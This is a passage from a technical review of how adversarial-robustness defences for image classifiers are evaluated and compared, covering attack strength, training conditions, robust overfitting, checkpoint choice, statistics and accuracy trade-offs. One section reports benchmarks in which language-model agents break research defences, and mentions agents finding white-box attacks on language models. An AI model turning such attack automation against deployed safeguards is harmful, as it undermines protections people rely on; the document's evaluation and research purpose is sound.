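The results also depend strongly on the settings. Increasing the dimension of each oscillator from 2 to 4 raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and lowered robust accuracy to 0.03%. This could be an extreme case of the trade-off, or the two-dimensional version may have seemed robust only because it obstructed the attack. In another table, two runs with the same listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, so either the table contains an error or the result is unstable.

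The comparison with other random defences is also misleading. The paper compares its 76.63% with 71.29% for DiffPure and 70.47% for Lee and Kim's purifier. Those last two figures are AutoAttack results, and Lee and Kim had already shown that PGD with averaged gradients lowers DiffPure to 51.13% or less and their own purifier to 55.82%.

The 76.63% score also cannot be ranked directly against those of deterministic models, which RobustBench tests with the standard version of AutoAttack. The version for random models runs two attacks instead of four and leaves out targeted APGD, the most dependable of the four. The score also depends on the number of runs used to decide each label.

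The simplest way to check the claim would be to remove the randomness. A version with fixed starting states had 76.81% robust accuracy and 85.25% clean accuracy, but the paper gives no standard AutoAttack result for it, which would be comparable with the RobustBench entries. An evaluator should then increase the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling, and transfer attacks from adversarially trained networks and from the four-dimensional version, whose gradients clearly work. The claim would be much more convincing if robust accuracy stayed above 70% when an input counts as an error if any attack on it succeeds, and if an independent team's adaptive attack also failed to lower it.

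### Can AI agents design the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested how far language models could do this work. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed images within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises.

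Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only about 13% of the defences in research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

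A later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and a combination of agents broke 37%. No scores for 2026 models appear to have been published, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents discovered white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

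### Comparing results from different attacks

Using the same attack on every defence can be even less fair than adapting the attack to each one, although a common objection to adaptive testing is that a high score may only mean the evaluator gave up early. Under AutoAttack, Lee and Kim's purifier scored 70.47%, while an adversarially trained network with the same architecture scored 63.38%. Under PGD with averaged gradients, the purifier fell to 55.82% and the adversarially trained network scored 66.01%. The network's lowest score was therefore higher than the purifier's, so AutoAttack alone had ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

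For defences of the same type, evaluators can agree on a strong shared test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, tests its purifier with exact gradients, 200 steps of PGD and 20 runs per step, as Li and colleagues did. For defences of different types, evaluators can run the same standard attacks on every defence, add an adaptive attack for each one, and take the worst result for each image. Reporting the scores from the standard attacks separately lets readers also compare the defences on the same test.

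The combined scores are still upper bounds, so a small lead means little if evaluators put much more effort into attacking one defence than another. Evaluators should report how many attacks they tried and how much computation they used. They could also make the effort more equal by giving the same capable agent the same amount of time to attack each defence.

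## Giving each defence the same training conditions

Even when two defences face equally strong attacks, one may score better for reasons other than the defence itself, such as a larger network, more training images or a better choice of when to stop training. Each of these can change robust accuracy by more than most new methods do.

The table lists changes, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They come from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) and an appendix by Wang and Liu. The first three rows use PGD attacks and the others use AutoAttack.

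| Change in training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet instead of an 18-layer ResNet | +3.5 | – | Rice and colleagues |
| 500,000 extra unlabelled images | +6.5 | – | Rice and colleagues |
| Best checkpoint instead of the end of training | +8.2 | – | Rice and colleagues |
| Weight averaging | +6.2 | −3.0 | Pan and Yao |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | +6.2 | −0.1 | Sournac and colleagues |
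| Training attacks of up to 10/255 late in training | +0.2 | −4.5 | Wang and Liu |

By comparison, adding RPAT to PGD training raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Data, architecture and computation

Because extra images help so much, Pan and Yao ban them from their benchmark. It retrains more than twenty methods, most of them fast, in a single codebase. They also warn that very large generated sets may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robust accuracy. The ban makes it easier to credit a gain to the training method, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the method still helps when more data is available. A method that works by reducing overfitting may add little once generated images have already removed it.

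The ranking of defences can also depend on the choice of data augmentation, which means random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips. Sournac and colleagues trained seven methods with four kinds of augmentation. With the basic kind, adding adversarial weight perturbation to PGD training raised the average of clean and robust accuracy from 68.4% to 69.4%. With Cutout, which masks part of each image, the same addition lowered the average from 68.2% to 67.7%.

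Using the same architecture is the easiest condition to meet, and testing each method on two network sizes shows whether it helps only small networks. Computation is harder to equalise. Sournac and colleagues trained every method for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), but an epoch on the same network took 291 seconds with one method and 545 with another.

The number of attack steps in training accounts for much of the computation. Papers use the name "PGD training" for different numbers of steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven, and Rice and colleagues used ten, which takes nearly 40% more backward passes per update. Single-step methods need far fewer passes. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, a single-step method called LIET reached 49.99% robust accuracy in 2,605 seconds, a little over a third of the 7,027 seconds that PGD training with weight averaging took to reach 50.49%. Because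 LIET also uses weight averaging, comparing it with PGD training without averaging, which scored 44.33%, would misleadingly make LIET seem almost 6 points more robust.

Some methods also train with a larger perturbation budget than the test allows. ReBAT, the baseline that Wang and Liu build on, can optionally raise the training budget from 8/255 to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate. Wang and Liu say this does not seem fully in line with the usual fairness setting, and they leave it out of their main comparison. In an appendix, they train both ReBAT and their own method with the larger budget.

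It is good practice to train each defence both with and without the larger training budget. Using the larger budget is not unfair in itself, since the test budget stays the same and any defence could be trained this way. But it changes where a model falls on the trade-off between standard and robust error, so if only one method uses it, we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the budget.

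### Weight decay and other small settings

Settings that papers mention only in an appendix can matter just as much. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that published methods used inconsistent basic settings. A slightly different weight decay, which controls how strongly training keeps the weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. A difference that large could hide a new method's benefit or be mistaken for one.

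Weight decay, at least, has become more uniform across papers. Pan and Yao, Sournac and colleagues, Wang and Liu, and *SORA* all use 0.0005.

Results can be even more sensitive to settings that belong to a single method. Pan proposes a safeguard for single-step training that resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls too far below its best value. On CIFAR-10, a run with a threshold of 8 points finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a run with the same random seed and a threshold of 10 points finished with 7.94%.

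### Robust overfitting

An adversarially trained model can lose robust accuracy on test images if training continues for too long, a problem that is rare in ordinary training. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found that it begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate.

Robust overfitting, a rise in robust error late in training, occurred on every dataset tested. Under ℓ∞ attacks, robust error on SVHN rose from a low of 39.0% to 45.6% by the end of training, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 71.9% to 78.6%. Further training of a published ImageNet model raised its robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the rise and made the best result worse. Larger networks had lower robust error but also overfitted.

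This changes how much credit later methods deserve. TRADES had seemed a large improvement on PGD training, with a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. But that figure came from an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from partway through training. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with both methods and compared the robust errors:

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
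|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

TRADES and PGD training have robust errors within one percentage point of each other at matching points in training. Comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the final PGD checkpoint gives TRADES a lead of 7.3 points, while comparing the best PGD checkpoint with the final TRADES checkpoint gives PGD training a lead of 7.4. With the same architecture and 20-step attack as in the original TRADES evaluation, early-stopped PGD training had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES.

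Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping can match almost all the gains claimed for newer training algorithms up to 2020. Their comparison with TRADES is strong evidence that this holds for TRADES. The comparison covers only robust error, so it isn't evidence against using the TRADES weight to balance standard and robust accuracy.

They also tested standard remedies for overfitting on an 18-layer network. Stopping training at a point chosen on held-out images gave a robust error of 46.9%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, had a robust error of 49.1% at the end of training, and Cutout had 48.8%. A tuned penalty on large weights ended at 55.2%, although its best checkpoint had reached 46.4%. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images was clearly better than early stopping alone, at 40.2%.

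Single-step training can fail much more suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, as in the collapse Pan recorded. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) detected such failures by running a PGD attack on one small batch of training images, which lets the trainer stop in time.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint therefore determines whether such a method looks weak or useless. FGSM training scores 37.28% under AutoAttack in the benchmark by Pan and Yao, who keep the best checkpoint. In Pan's three runs under the same protocol, the collapse came around epoch 20 of 100. Keeping the last checkpoint would probably have given a score near zero.

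### Choosing the checkpoint

If researchers pick the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the test set, they have used the test set for a training decision, and the score no longer measures performance on unseen images. They can avoid this by holding back some training images as a validation set, choosing the checkpoint on those, and running the test once. Rice and colleagues did this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their chosen checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

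So using the test set gave an advantage of only 0.2 points in that experiment. But many published improvements are hardly larger, and the advantage could grow if researchers also choose their settings on the test set. A validation set of 1,000 images takes only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, so there is little reason not to use one.

The attack used to select checkpoints also matters. Pan and Yao, like many others, select them by accuracy under ten-step PGD. SSAT, one of the single-step methods in their benchmark, scores 52.40% under that attack but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. PGD training without averaging scores 48.35% and 44.33% respectively. Ten-step PGD therefore ranks these two methods in the wrong order, and using it to select checkpoints could also lead to the wrong choice within a run. Pan reports a run that kept high robust accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD even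 though its robustness on the test set had collapsed. Testing a few candidate checkpoints on the validation set with a stronger attack would reduce this risk.

Reporting the last checkpoint next to the best one shows how much a result depends on stopping training at the right time. Wang and Liu report both checkpoints for ReBAT with and without RPAT, on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

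| Method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09% / 50.72% | 82.05% / 50.70% |
| ReBAT with RPAT | 82.63% / 51.00% | 82.76% / 50.71% |
| ReBAT, larger training budget | 77.57% / 50.91% | 78.82% / 51.09% |
| ReBAT with RPAT, larger training budget | 79.25% / 51.25% | 79.47% / 51.09% |

RPAT appears to improve robust accuracy by about 0.3 points at the best checkpoint, but at the last checkpoint the two methods are practically equal in robust accuracy and only the gain in clean accuracy remains. In the third row, the checkpoint Wang and Liu chose by accuracy under 20-step PGD is worse than the last one in both clean and robust accuracy.

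Their main tables are less informative because they list last-checkpoint scores for RPAT but not for the baselines. Wang and Liu take the small differences between best and last checkpoints as evidence that RPAT does not suffer from serious robust overfitting. But these runs lasted 110 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, which left only ten epochs for overfitting to develop. The baselines might have shown equally small differences. Wang and Liu also don't mention a validation set, so they may have chosen the "best" checkpoints by their scores on the test images.

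### Copied and reproduced baselines

To compare a new method with older ones, researchers can either retrain the older ones or copy their published scores. Copying saves computation, but the copied scores may come from different training conditions. PGD training of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 scores 44.33% under AutoAttack in one paper (Pan and Yao, without weight averaging), 46.74% in another (Wang and Liu) and 50.49% with averaging. PGD training with RPAT scores 48.00%, which is 3.7 points better than the first baseline, 1.3 points better than the second and 2.5 points worse than the third. The second comparison is the right one, because Wang and Liu trained both models in the same way.

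The paper's comparison with twelve other recent methods combines scores from the papers that introduced them, two later papers and its own runs. The tables don't give the source of each score, so readers can't tell which differences are due to the methods themselves.

Copying baseline scores is reasonable when the conditions are the same. Pan takes all baseline scores from the released results of the *FastAT Benchmark* and trains the new method under the benchmark's protocol, with the same networks, number of epochs, validation split and attacks. The methods still differ in computation and tuning. Pan's method takes 1.05 hours per run, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest competing fast methods.

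### Unequal tuning

Researchers usually know their own method best and try more settings for it. On CIFAR-100, Pan tuned the weights of two penalties on differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. Robust accuracy was 11.2% with the first weight at 4.0, the value used on CIFAR-10, and 26.6% with it at 1.0. The best combination, with the first weight at 1.25, reached 27.15%. LIET, the strongest competing fast method, scored 26.64% without any new tuning. Pan's half-point lead therefore appeared only in the last stage of tuning, and a similar search might have improved LIET by as much.

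The same experiment casts doubt on NuAT's CIFAR-100 score in the benchmark. NuAT, which uses the same kind of penalty as the first one, has 50.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100. Pan's method failed in a similar way when its penalty was larger, so NuAT may have needed a different setting more than a different design. Pan and Yao give each method its own settings file but do not explain how they chose the values.

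*SORA* compares defences without tuning them for each dataset. It runs its single-step method with one fixed setting on six datasets and four architectures, and gives each rival the single best setting from earlier work. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA had 84.88% clean and 35.54% robust accuracy, while two rivals, N-FGSM and AAER, had robust accuracies of about 1.9%. The paper also describes a search for better settings for the rivals, and reports finding none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

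This test is useful for someone who can't tune a method on each new dataset, but it does not show which method is best after tuning. It may also favour SORA, because SORA's designers studied PathMNIST while analysing their method, whereas the other methods' settings came from papers that mostly used other datasets.

### When equal settings are unfair

Forcing identical settings on every method can itself bias the comparison. Plain PGD training does best soon after the learning rate first falls, while training with many generated images keeps improving for longer. A long schedule judged at the last epoch would penalise plain PGD training, and a short schedule would penalise training with generated images, so neither would show which method is better when used properly.

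Techniques applied to every method can also help some methods more than others. Pan found that in some single-step methods the averaged weights stay robust through a collapse, whereas in plain FGSM training they eventually collapse too. This counts against Pan and Yao's argument that weight averaging and label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, give no method an advantage because every method uses both.

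Sournac and colleagues chose a compromise in July 2026. For each comparison, they fixed the architecture, augmentation, type of optimiser, number of epochs and threat model, and trained every method with the same three random seeds. Where possible, they kept each method's recommended settings. The learning rate therefore started at 0.1 and fell in steps for five methods, but started at 0.2 and fell smoothly for EV-AT (their own method) and IKL-AT (a relative of TRADES).

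EV-AT trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each label, and it also uses adversarial weight perturbation. Without the perturbation, its robust accuracy in one setting fell from 56.15% to 49.97%, below the 52.17% of plain PGD training, although its clean accuracy remained higher. EV-AT's gain in robustness over plain PGD training in that setting therefore depends on the perturbation, which plain PGD training does not use.

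IKL-AT is a fairer comparison for EV-AT because both use the same learning rate, schedule and weight perturbation. EV-AT's clean accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher than IKL-AT's under all four kinds of augmentation, while their robust accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points in either direction. The benchmark's settings were published and its components were tested separately, so it is controlled well enough to support the more modest conclusion that EV-AT improves clean accuracy with little change in robust accuracy.

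Giving every method, including the baseline, the same number of tuning trials deals with most of these problems. Each method may still use its own learning rate, schedule and penalties. Researchers set the range of values in advance, choose each method's best settings on validation images, and evaluate them on the test set once. For a baseline with no special settings, they use the trials to tune the learning rate, weight decay and length of training, which often helps the baseline more than readers would expect.

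The same number of trials can take very different amounts of computation. At the speeds that Pan and Yao measured, 20 trials of PGD training with averaging would take 39 hours, while 20 trials of LIET would take about 14. Giving each defence the same number of trials is sensible if the aim is to find the most robust model, but if computation is limited, it is fairer to give each the same number of hours, including tuning. In 39 hours, LIET could have 54 trials, or fewer trials with longer training.

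### What a paper needs to state

To check a comparison, a reader needs the following for every method, including the baselines:

- The number and source of the training images, including generated ones, and the augmentation.
- The architecture, the number of epochs and the total training time on named hardware.
- The training attack's budget, step size and number of steps, and any change to them during training.
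- The learning rate and its schedule, the weight decay, and any weight averaging or weight perturbation.
- The images and the attack used to choose the checkpoint, with clean and robust accuracy at both the best and the last checkpoint.
- The number of settings tried, the range searched and the images used to choose among them.
- The origin of each score: a new run, or a named paper whose conditions match.

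## Deciding whether one defence is better than another

Two defences can differ in measured accuracy by chance, even after equal training and equally strong attacks, because the test images and the training runs are both samples. If the difference is real, one defence may have higher robust accuracy and the other higher clean accuracy. Choosing between them then requires estimating how often attacks occur and how much harm each kind of error does.

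### Sampling error and the paired test

If a model labels a share *p* of *n* test images correctly, the typical distance between that score and its accuracy on unlimited images of the same kind is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Accuracy measured on a sample of images varies by chance around the true accuracy, and statisticians call the typical size of this variation the standard error of the estimate. This report calls it "sampling error" because "standard error" here means a model's error on unchanged images. At 50% accuracy, the sampling error is 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000. The true accuracy usually lies within two sampling errors of the score, so a score of 50% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true accuracy from 47% to 53%.

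Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the lead. If the first model alone is right on *n*₁ images and the second alone on *n*₂, the first model leads by *n*₁ − *n*₂ images, with a sampling error of about √(*n*₁ + *n*₂). McNemar's test compares these two counts, and it also works for robust accuracy, even if the adaptive attacks differ between models.

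According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Peng and others raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.69% to 71.07% in 2023 by modifying the network's architecture. The new model's lead is 38 images out of 10,000. If the two models disagreed on 1,000 images, with the new one right on 519 and the old one right on 481, the sampling error of the lead would be about 32 images. The lead would be 1.2 times that error, and two equally good models would differ by at least this much nearly a quarter of the time.

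If two models disagree on 1,000 images, a lead of two sampling errors is 63 images, or 0.63 points. A lead of 38 images would reach that threshold only if the models disagreed on about 360 images or fewer. The next record, 73.71%, was 264 images higher, which is more than four sampling errors even with 4,000 disagreements.

### Variation between training runs

A paired test compares two particular networks, not the methods that produced them. Retraining with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images, gives a network with slightly different accuracy.

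On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy usually varies little between training runs. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points over five runs of adversarial training on a ResNet-18. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports 0.06 to 0.07 points over three runs of its own methods. Repeating only the attack produces much less variation. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021), four runs of a learned attack on the same networks differed by at most 0.02 points.

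Some methods are far less stable. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the standard deviation over three seeds ranges from 0.08 to 25.27 points. The largest is for ELLE, a fast method with a mean robust accuracy of 32.46%. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce these figures, so probably one run collapsed and the mean is far from all three results. Under ten-step PGD, a weaker attack, the deviation was only 3.46 points, so most of the instability did not show. Stability can also depend on data augmentation. Sournac and colleagues found a deviation of 0.35 points for TRADES with basic augmentation and 7.76 with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image.

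To compare two methods with *k* runs each and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, divide the difference between their means by

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{k}}$$

In Pan and Yao's results, NuAT leads LIET by 0.11 points. The standard error of that difference (the statistical measure, not error on clean images) is 0.14 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. PGD training with weight averaging leads NuAT by 0.39 points, which is 2.9 times the standard error of the difference. Three runs per method give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a lead must be about 2.8 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual 2. This lead is just large enough. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points, researchers need about eight runs of each method for a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points. More runs do not remove the uncertainty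 that comes from the test images.

Reporting only the best seed inflates the score. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.18 points, the best of five runs exceeds the average by about 0.2 points, which is as large as some published improvements. The best seed's advantage may also disappear on new images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better than average on another.

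Le and Cao studied mathematical proofs of robustness. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds and tried to prove each one robust on 100 images. The standard deviation across networks was 0.057 points for clean accuracy, but 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof at a budget of 0.007. They list 11 papers on proven robustness that report improvements of only 2 to 10 points and give no confidence intervals. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those papers, because Le and Cao describe only ordinary training, and networks trained to be provably robust may vary much less. Le and Cao also measured the largest variation at a budget where the average share of images with a proof was falling steeply, from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008.

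### Dominance and the frontier

One defence dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and robust accuracy and better in at least one. The frontier is the set of defences that no other defence dominates. Someone who cares only about these two accuracies has no reason to choose a defence outside the frontier.

Only three of the 21 methods in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 table are on the frontier, the first three below.

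| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 2,876 s |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |

Being on the frontier does not make a defence a good choice. Plain PGD training is on it because its clean accuracy is 0.25 points higher than that of GAT, a fast method with a guided attack, but its robust accuracy is almost 5 points lower. The frontier also depends on which measures the evaluator includes. Adding training time puts NuAT and LIET back on it. Pan and Yao base their frontier on robust accuracy and training time, and GAT is not on it because another fast method is slightly more robust and takes less time to train. They conclude that no method is best on every measure.

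Comparing one result from each method can also mislead if one of them has a setting that trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, such as the TRADES weight. Suppose a new method has 84.5% clean and 49.0% robust accuracy. Compared with the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained with a TRADES weight of 5 (81.72% and 50.64%), it seems to gain 2.8 points of clean accuracy and lose 1.6 points of robust accuracy. But TRADES reached 85.22% and 48.22% with a weight of 2, and 83.82% and 49.67% with a weight of 3. The new method lies almost exactly on the line between these two results, so its trade-off is no better than what TRADES would give with a different weight.

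Joining two models' points with a straight line is valid because a defender could pick one of the two at random for each input. The expected clean accuracy would then be the average of the two models' clean accuracies, weighted by how often each is used, and the expected robust accuracy would be at least the same weighted average of their robust accuracies. A new method should therefore lie above the line between existing models, and it isn't enough that neither of them dominates it.

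Deng and colleagues proposed comparing architectures by their whole trade-off curves. They minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary and adversarial losses, repeat this for many weights, and join the resulting points. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* shows how much rankings can change along such a curve. When the weight in its method is 0, the method has lower robust accuracy than two of its rivals and lower clean accuracy than one. When the weight is 6, it has higher robust accuracy than all of them but lower clean accuracy than two. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that the order can also change with the perturbation budget.

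### Combining the two accuracies in one score

When neither defence dominates, papers often rank them by a single score. With *c* for clean accuracy and *r* for robust accuracy, the two common ones are the plain mean and the harmonic mean, which some papers call the Natural-Robustness Ratio:

$$M = \frac{c+r}{2} \qquad\qquad H = \frac{2cr}{c+r}$$

Sournac and colleagues use the plain mean. Wang and Liu report both, as do Wang and colleagues in the April 2026 study that introduced RAAT.

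The unweighted mean of standard and robust accuracy is the expected accuracy if half of all inputs are attacked. Few applications are likely to face attacks that often, so the mean gives robustness more weight than most users would.

The attack rate implied by the harmonic mean of clean accuracy (*c*) and robust accuracy (*r*) varies from model to model. For small changes, one point of robust accuracy raises the mean as much as (*c*/*r*)² points of clean accuracy. At 83% clean and 47% robust accuracy, that is about 3.1 points, equivalent to assuming that 76% of inputs are attacked. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, with 93.68% and 73.71%, the implied rate is 62%. For a CIFAR-100 model with 58.53% and 25.65%, it is 84%. The implied rate rises as robust accuracy falls relative to clean accuracy, even though a model's weakness isn't evidence of how often people attack it.

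The harmonic mean of standard and robust accuracy depends on how high the two accuracies are as well as on how balanced they are. A model with 60% on both has a harmonic mean of 60%, while one with 90% and 50% has a harmonic mean of 64.3%. Wang and Liu are therefore only partly right to describe it as a measure of balance and to suggest that a low value means that a model favours one accuracy over the other.

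The plain mean and the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy can rank two defences differently. In Wang and Liu's comparison on CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging has 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy, and ReBAT has 82.09% and 50.72%. Weight averaging is 0.29 points higher on the plain mean, but ReBAT is 0.24 points higher on the harmonic mean, so if a paper reports only one mean, that choice determines which defence looks better.

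### The break-even attack rate

It is more informative to calculate how common attacks must be before the more robust defence becomes the better choice. If a share *q* of inputs is attacked, the expected accuracy is (1 − *q*)*c* + *qr*. For a first defence with higher clean accuracy and a second with higher robust accuracy, the two are equal at

$$q^* = \frac{c_1-c_2}{(c_1-c_2)+(r_2-r_1)}$$

The denominator is the difference between their boundary errors.

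Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both PGD training and TRADES, and averaged three runs of each. PGD training reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while TRADES reached 79.67% and 47.62%. PGD training scores higher on both the plain mean of the two accuracies (64.83 to 63.65) and their harmonic mean (59.78 to 59.61). TRADES loses 3.25 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.88 points of robust accuracy, so *q*\* is 3.25/(3.25 + 0.88), or about 79%.

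| Share of inputs attacked | Expected accuracy, PGD training | Expected accuracy, TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.92% | 79.67% |
| 10% | 79.30% | 76.47% |
| 50% | 64.83% | 63.65% |
| 79% | 54.34% | 54.35% |
| 100% | 46.74% | 47.62% |

The 79% break-even rate is uncertain because it depends on a lead in robust accuracy of less than one percentage point. If the ± figures in the table by Wang and colleagues are standard deviations, variation between runs alone makes any lead from about 0.4 to 1.35 points plausible, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from 71% to 89%. Someone choosing from the whole table wouldn't need this calculation, because Consistency-AT scores higher than both defences, with 83.42% standard accuracy and 47.72% robust accuracy, although its robust lead over TRADES could easily be due to chance.

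One can use the same formula to decide whether to use a defence at all. In the 2019 CIFAR-10 example, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised robust accuracy by 42.3 points, so it reduces total errors only if more than 16% of inputs are attacked.

These rates assume that every attack is as strong as the one in the test and that all errors are equally costly. In a spam filter or a malware detector, an error that an attacker caused on purpose may do much more harm than an ordinary one. If each error under attack costs *k* times as much as an error on an unchanged input, the robust gain in the denominator is multiplied by *k*:

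| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary error | Adversarial over ordinary training (2019 figures) | TRADES over PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 27.0% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 3.6% |

In the 2019 example, if attackers target one input in a thousand, adversarial training is not justified even when an error on an attacked input is a hundred times as harmful as an error on a clean one. If they target two in a hundred, it is justified when the error is ten times as harmful. The choice between TRADES and PGD training depends much less on security concerns, because TRADES gains so little robust accuracy for the clean accuracy it loses.

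### Losses that differ between classes

Average error can also hide which classes a defence harms. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training and measured the errors for each class. The table shows the two classes with the highest standard error without adversarial training and the two with the lowest. Robust error without adversarial training was 100% for all four. The last column shows the result of the break-even formula for each class, with all errors weighted equally.

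| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, PGD training | Robust error, PGD training | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 58% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 34% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 6% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 5% |

(The paper's text and abstract give slightly different figures for cats.)

PGD training raised standard error by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 points for cars, yet it protected cars far better. It would be worthwhile for cars if attackers altered 6% of car images, but for cats only if they altered more than half of cat images.

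Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder. The gap in error between hard and easy classes did widen in absolute terms, but standard error roughly tripled for cats, dogs and cars alike, so cats were about six times as error-prone as cars both before and after. Part of the wider gap may therefore reflect a higher overall error rate.

Their theoretical example separates the two effects. Two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means, and one class is more spread out, so it is harder to classify. As in the Gaussian formula of Bhagoji and colleagues, an attacker in effect moves each mean ε towards the other. With less distance between the classes, the difference in spread matters more, and the best boundary moves towards the harder class. For two features with means of 2 and −2, variances of 2 and 1, and ε = 0.5, a short calculation shows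 that robust training raises the standard error from 1.12% to 1.48% for the harder class and lowers it from 0.76% to 0.50% for the easier one. Robust training can therefore shift errors onto one class with little change in the average, which here rises only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

The same classes are weak in many models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench that were trained for ℓ2 robustness. It measured each class by a guaranteed margin rather than by robust accuracy. The margin is based on how much more confident the model is in the correct label than in any other. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the models and dogs in the other four.

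Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher overall scores have a wider gap between their best and worst classes, which they interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness. Their own tables weaken that interpretation. A model with larger margins on all classes will tend to have larger differences between them. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, was lower in the five highest-scoring models (0.11 to 0.14) than in the other twelve (0.18 to 0.33). Each of those five also had a larger margin on its worst class than any of the other models had on theirs.

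Several later training methods try to narrow the gap between classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes some that give each class its own loss weight or perturbation size, and one that trains directly for the worst class. Average accuracy could easily fail to show their benefit, so an evaluator should also report clean and robust accuracy for the worst class.

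Figures for single classes are noisier. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which gives a sampling error of up to 1.6 points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, which gives up to 5 points. Even if all 100 classes were equally robust, sampling error alone would make the lowest score look bad. On datasets with many classes, it is safer to identify the weak classes on one set of images and measure their accuracy on another.
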